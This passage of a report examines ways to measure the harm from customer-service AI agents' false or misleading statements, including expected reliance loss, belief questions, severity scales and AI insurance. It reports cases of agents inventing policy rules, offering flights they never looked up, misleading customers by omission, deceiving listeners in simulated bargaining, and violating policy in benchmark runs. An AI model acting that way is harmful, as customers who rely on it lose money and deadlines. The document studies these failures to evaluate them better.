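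At least one customer-service benchmark already requires agents to pass such a check. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents on 213 tasks in airline service, healthcare human resources and IT support. A call passes on accuracy only if the final database is correct, the agent stayed faithful to the policy and its data, and its speech came out correctly. The agent built on OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 got the database right in 74% of calls but passed all three checks in only 47%. Speech errors were rare, so most of the difference comes from unfaithful statements or actions.

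The judge's faithfulness ratings also agreed with human raters' at least as well as human raters agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa was 0.84 between the judge and human raters and 0.74 among human raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Finding out whether an agent misstates the policy doesn't require a follow-up phase. But a company choosing between two imperfect agents, or a developer deciding which error to fix first, also needs to know how much harm each error causes.

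### What an error count leaves out

In one τ-bench run that Cao and colleagues examined, Mistral-Large-3 invented a rule about when Sophia Taylor could buy travel insurance. It also offered her flight HAT385 from Charlotte to Phoenix for an extra $20, without having searched for any flights. Cao and colleagues point out that at the airport she would find her old reservation still active and no flight HAT385. The scoring treats both errors alike, although the flight offer could cost her a hotel room and a last-minute ticket, while the insurance rule might cost her nothing.

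*Expected reliance loss* puts the cost back in. For one false statement, it is the probability that the customer acts on it multiplied by the loss if they do. For an agent, it is the sum over all the false statements in a set of conversations:

expected reliance loss = Σ (reliance rate × loss)

The loss is the difference from what the customer would have had after hearing the true rule. Suppose two airline agents each handle 1,000 conversations, with invented numbers:

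| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 10, about lounge hours | 1, about a refund deadline |
| Reliance rate | 20% | 50% |
| Loss for each customer who relies | $5 | $650 |
| Expected reliance loss | 10 × 0.2 × $5 = $10 | 1 × 0.5 × $650 = $325 |

Counting errors makes B look ten times better than A. By expected loss, B is more than 30 times worse.

The reliance rates are the weakest part of this calculation, but here they hardly affect the ranking. If A's figures stay the same, B is the better agent only if its reliance rate is below $10 / $650, or about 1.5%. Even at 3%, the rate in the invented example for lamp customers who hear about returns in passing, B's expected loss would be $19.50, compared with $10 for A. The rate matters more when the losses from the two errors are closer. If B's error cost $50 instead of $650, B would be the better agent at any reliance rate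 below 20%.

A rare, expensive error is also easy to miss. If B makes its mistake once in 1,000 conversations on average, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no such mistake, and B's expected loss would then appear to be zero. With 3,000 conversations, that chance falls to 5%. Testers could find such mistakes with fewer conversations by asking the agent many more questions about refunds and deadlines, then adjusting the results for how often real customers ask them.

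False alarms cause the opposite problem. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of the time would flag about ten of B's accurate conversations for every real error. People would have to check the flagged statements before anyone multiplied the number of real errors by $650.

Adding up the losses can also count the same money twice. Suppose an agent falsely tells the lamp customer that she has 90 days to return the lamp and that she doesn't need the original box. She throws the box away and tries to return the lamp on day 45. The shop has two reasons to refuse, but she loses $120 only once, so the score should cap the total at what she could lose.

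A program can calculate the score from the transcript, using a reliance rate from human data and a loss from the price list. The simulated customer doesn't need to act on the false information.

### Asking the customer what she believes

An agent can mislead a customer without saying anything false. Suppose the lamp customer asks how returns work, and the agent replies that she can print a return label from her account at any time and that postage is free. Both statements are true, but the agent has left out the 30-day limit, and the customer may well conclude that there isn't one.

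A statement check would pass this answer. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* instructs its judge to exclude omissions and steering from the list of false claims, and never to count a true statement as one. This is reasonable for counting false claims, but the count misses any harm that omissions or steering do to the customer.

Another method is to question the simulated customer once the conversation is over. What is the last day she can return the lamp? Who pays the postage? The program then compares her answers with the policy. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, use this idea to measure deception. They describe the situation as a list of facts, each either true (1) or false (0). A language model reads the dialogue from the listener's side and reports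 the listener's belief about each fact. The score, which they call *belief misalignment*, is

belief misalignment = (D_after − D_before) / n

where D is the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth, added up over all the facts, and n is the number of messages the speaker sent. A positive score means the conversation left the listener further from the truth.

In the lamp example, the shop refuses returns after day 30, and return postage is free. Before the conversation, the customer thinks each of these two facts is 50% likely, so D is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Afterwards she is certain that postage is free but thinks the 30-day limit is only 10% likely, so D is 0 + 0.9 = 0.9. If the agent sent one message, belief misalignment is −0.1. By this measure the agent has informed her, although she now stands to lose $120.

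The formula gives both facts the same weight, so a true statement about postage can cancel out a missing deadline. A customer-service benchmark should report each belief separately or weight it by the money at stake. It should also not divide by n, because otherwise an agent could halve the score by sending twice as many messages.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested belief misalignment on simulated conversations in which one model tried to persuade or bargain with another. Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and at 0.61 with a count of false statements. They correlated at 0.74 with a third measure, how much the listener's beliefs moved in any direction. The difference between 0.74 and 0.79 is small for 60 dialogues.

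Of the four tasks, conversations in which a charity worker asked for a donation had the lowest rate of false statements but the highest belief misalignment. Bargaining over a set of items had the highest rate of false statements and the lowest belief misalignment. The results vary a lot within each task, but they suggest that counting false statements can be quite different from counting false beliefs.

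The listener in these experiments is deliberately naive and assumes that whatever the speaker states is almost certainly true. Real customers are at least sometimes more suspicious. The human raters judged how deceptive the speaker was, but nobody tested whether people reading the same messages would form the beliefs that the model reported.

Questioning a simulated customer can also change what she does next. Asking her whether there is a deadline tells her there might be one, so the program should question a copy of her and let the original continue to any follow-up phase. To detect omissions, the questions should cover rules the agent never mentioned. Most of the questions can come from the written policy.

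Even accurate answers to questions about belief would measure only part of reliance. In the invented example of 100 customers who wanted to return their lamps, 70 believed the false deadline, and 30 of those 70 missed the real one. The answers would identify the 70 but not which 30 missed the deadline. They also wouldn't identify people like the laptop users who doubted the chatbot's advice and followed it anyway.

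### Weighting errors by severity

EVA-Bench has a rough severity scale. Its judge rates faithfulness on three levels and gives the lowest rating to errors with a material effect, such as misstating a fee or an eligibility rule that the caller could act on. This separates serious errors from trivial ones, but an error about a $5 fee can get the same rating as one about a $650 refund.

Medical researchers have developed finer scales. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) presents a benchmark of 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. It lists 4,249 things a doctor might plausibly do in these cases. Three doctors independently rated each one from 1 to 9, on a scale that covers both harmful advice and harmful omissions. A rating of 1 means that doing it could cause severe harm, and 9 means that failing to do it could.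 Ratings of 2 and 8 stand for moderate harm, 3 and 7 for mild harm, and 4 to 6 for uncertainty.

A language model matches each AI system's advice to the list. A moderate error then counts 8 times as much as a mild one, and a severe error 24 times as much. A severe error drops to moderate unless all three doctors rated it severe.

The doctors agreed well, with their three ratings within two points of each other for 95.5% of the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate. The automatic grader matched the doctors (kappa 0.80) about as well as they matched each other (kappa 0.78).

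Between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, depending on the system. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, which a check for false statements would have missed. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so the benchmark doesn't reward an AI for withholding advice.

*IatroBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, scores omissions and harmful advice separately. All six models it tested did worse on omissions, averaging from 0.79 to 2.28, than on harmful advice, where none averaged more than 0.61. Anthropic's Opus, which was also the judge, had the best omission score.

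Customer-service experts could rate a company's rules in the same way, once for misstating each rule and once for leaving it out when a customer asks. But severity levels are a crude substitute for measuring harm in money. Wu and colleagues chose the weights 1:8:24 because small changes to them barely affected the ranking of the AI systems, not because they had found a severe harm to be 24 times as bad as a mild one.

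The ranking of the two airline agents depends on how experts rate the severity of each error. If they rate the error about lounge hours as mild and the one about the refund deadline as severe, A scores 10 and B scores 24, so B is worse, but only by a factor of 2.4. If they rate the refund error as moderate instead, B scores 8 and becomes the better agent. A benchmark should use dollar amounts wherever the policy and price list provide them, and keep severity levels for harms without a price, such as distress.

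The NOHARM scores also assume that a doctor applies the AI's advice directly, a reliance rate of 100%. But in Wu and colleagues' own trial, 101 doctors worked on cases, some with an AI assistant, and often left the assistant's good recommendations out of their plans. The trial doesn't give a reliance rate for bad recommendations, but it shows that doctors don't simply copy what an AI tells them.

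Expert ratings are slow to collect, and *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes replacing the doctors with a panel of language models. It includes economic harm, which Wu and colleagues told their raters to ignore. Such a panel could estimate what each false rule might cost a customer, though someone would have to check its estimates against real losses.

Automatic judges can already score transcripts on a large scale. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, scored 48,540 simulated conversations on 809 measures of whether an assistant supports or undermines its user's wellbeing. In 83.3% of the cases that experts reviewed, most of them agreed with the judge. Despite the benchmark's name, the judge rates the assistant's behaviour during a six-turn conversation, and nobody observes what happens to the user.

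### Do insurers put a price on false statements?

Insurers price agents' mistakes, so they might already have a way of weighting false statements. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting from severity × probability × usage. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents, and several co-authors work for insurers such as QBE and Generali.

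Insurers would estimate the severity of losses from past incidents and from red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail as badly as possible. Records of AI losses are still too scarce to show how likely a loss is, so Trout and colleagues suggest simulating normal use and counting the failures. An insurer that did this might use much the same tests as a benchmark developer and miss the same problems.

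The formula has no separate reliance rate. When severity is estimated from past claims, it already largely accounts for reliance, because a customer who ignored a false answer rarely has anything to claim. But severity estimated this way measures what the company pays, not what its customers lose. In the invented bereavement-fare example, customers lost $24,000 and recovered $3,100 in vouchers and awards, so a premium based on those payments would reflect about 13% of the harm. An agent that wrongly told people they had no claim could look very safe to an insurer, because those people would never ask for money.

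Some insurers advertise cover for false statements by AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers say that eight of the products, including ones from Armilla, Munich Re and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, cover hallucination, the usual term for an AI making things up. The paper relied on public materials rather than signed contracts, so it doesn't show what the insurers would pay.

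Other insurers have moved to exclude these losses. W. R. Berkley filed an "absolute" AI exclusion in late 2025. Standard exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026, and any US insurer that uses the industry's common forms can adopt them. Under older policies that don't mention AI, a false rule might count as a professional error, a technology failure or neither.

Insurance can cover a false statement, usually through the legal claim that follows it. Neither paper gives a price for a particular kind of statement, such as a wrong refund deadline. Trout and colleagues note that public incident databases rarely include dollar costs, so outsiders can't easily estimate such a price.

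*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) proposes a scheme that avoids lawyers and claims handlers. The company that provides the agent makes a promise that a program can check, for example that the agent will cancel only eligible orders, and deposits money to back it. Software records the agent's tool calls. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a claim with a small deposit, and an independent verifier runs the check on the record. If the verifier finds a violation, the user receives a fixed payment.

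Hua and colleagues tested the checks on the airline and shop tasks of τ³-bench, using two models as service agents. Three language models labelled the runs and found policy violations in 274 of 327. The checks detected 49 of these (18%). When Hua and colleagues added a step that recorded the customer's approval in a form the program could read, detection rose to 164 (60%).

The checks still missed 110 runs, and 81 of those depended on whether something the agent told the customer had come from the customer or from the tools. A program can't determine that from a list of tool calls, because it has to understand the conversation. The scheme covers actions, and a false rule usually appears only in what the agent says. In the lamp example, the record would show a correct change of address and nothing about 90 days.

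The payment is the same whether the customer lost $5 or $650, and Hua and colleagues haven't modelled how to set it. Customers also have to notice the violation themselves.

They recommend designing agents to record more information in a structured form, which could let the program check some of the agent's statements. For example, a shop could make its agent look up the return period with a tool and show the customer the result word for word. The program could then check that the customer saw "30 days", though it still couldn't check anything the agent added in its own words.

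### Which method to use

| Method | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement check | The transcript, the written policy, a judge, and people to confirm its findings | False rules, even if nobody would act on them | Misleading omissions, and what each error costs |
| Belief questions | A simulated customer and a list of facts to ask about | False beliefs, including those left by true but incomplete answers | Whether the customer would act, and what she would lose |
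| Weighted loss | A statement check, plus a reliance rate and a loss for each false rule | Rare, expensive errors that an error count hides | Omissions, unless someone adds them, and losses that aren't in the price list |
| Follow-up phase | A simulated world with a clock, the true policy, and human data on reliance | Missed deadlines, later mistakes that build on the first, and chances to recover | Anything the author didn't simulate, and reactions that simulated customers don't share with people |

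In simple cases, weighted loss and a follow-up phase give the same result. The $240 average in the bereavement-fare example is the 60% reliance rate multiplied by the $400 loss, so the simulation is unnecessary if both numbers are already known. If the benchmark sets the reliance rate from human data, as it probably should, the follow-up phase is worth running only when events after the conversation change the result.

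Ms F, for example, transferred more to Revolut than the real limit on her savings pot. Her loss came from the way Revolut returned the surplus, so someone filling in a table of losses for wrong deposit limits might reasonably have written £0. A follow-up phase could reveal this loss only if its author had thought to simulate a failed transfer.

Another reason to start with the transcript is that it takes less computation. A statement check needs one pass through each conversation, while a follow-up phase needs many runs for every false rule. Benchmark designers could check every statement, ask belief questions wherever the agent discussed a rule, and rank the errors by weighted loss. They could then run the follow-up phase only for the few highest-ranked errors and those whose cost can't be calculated from the price list.
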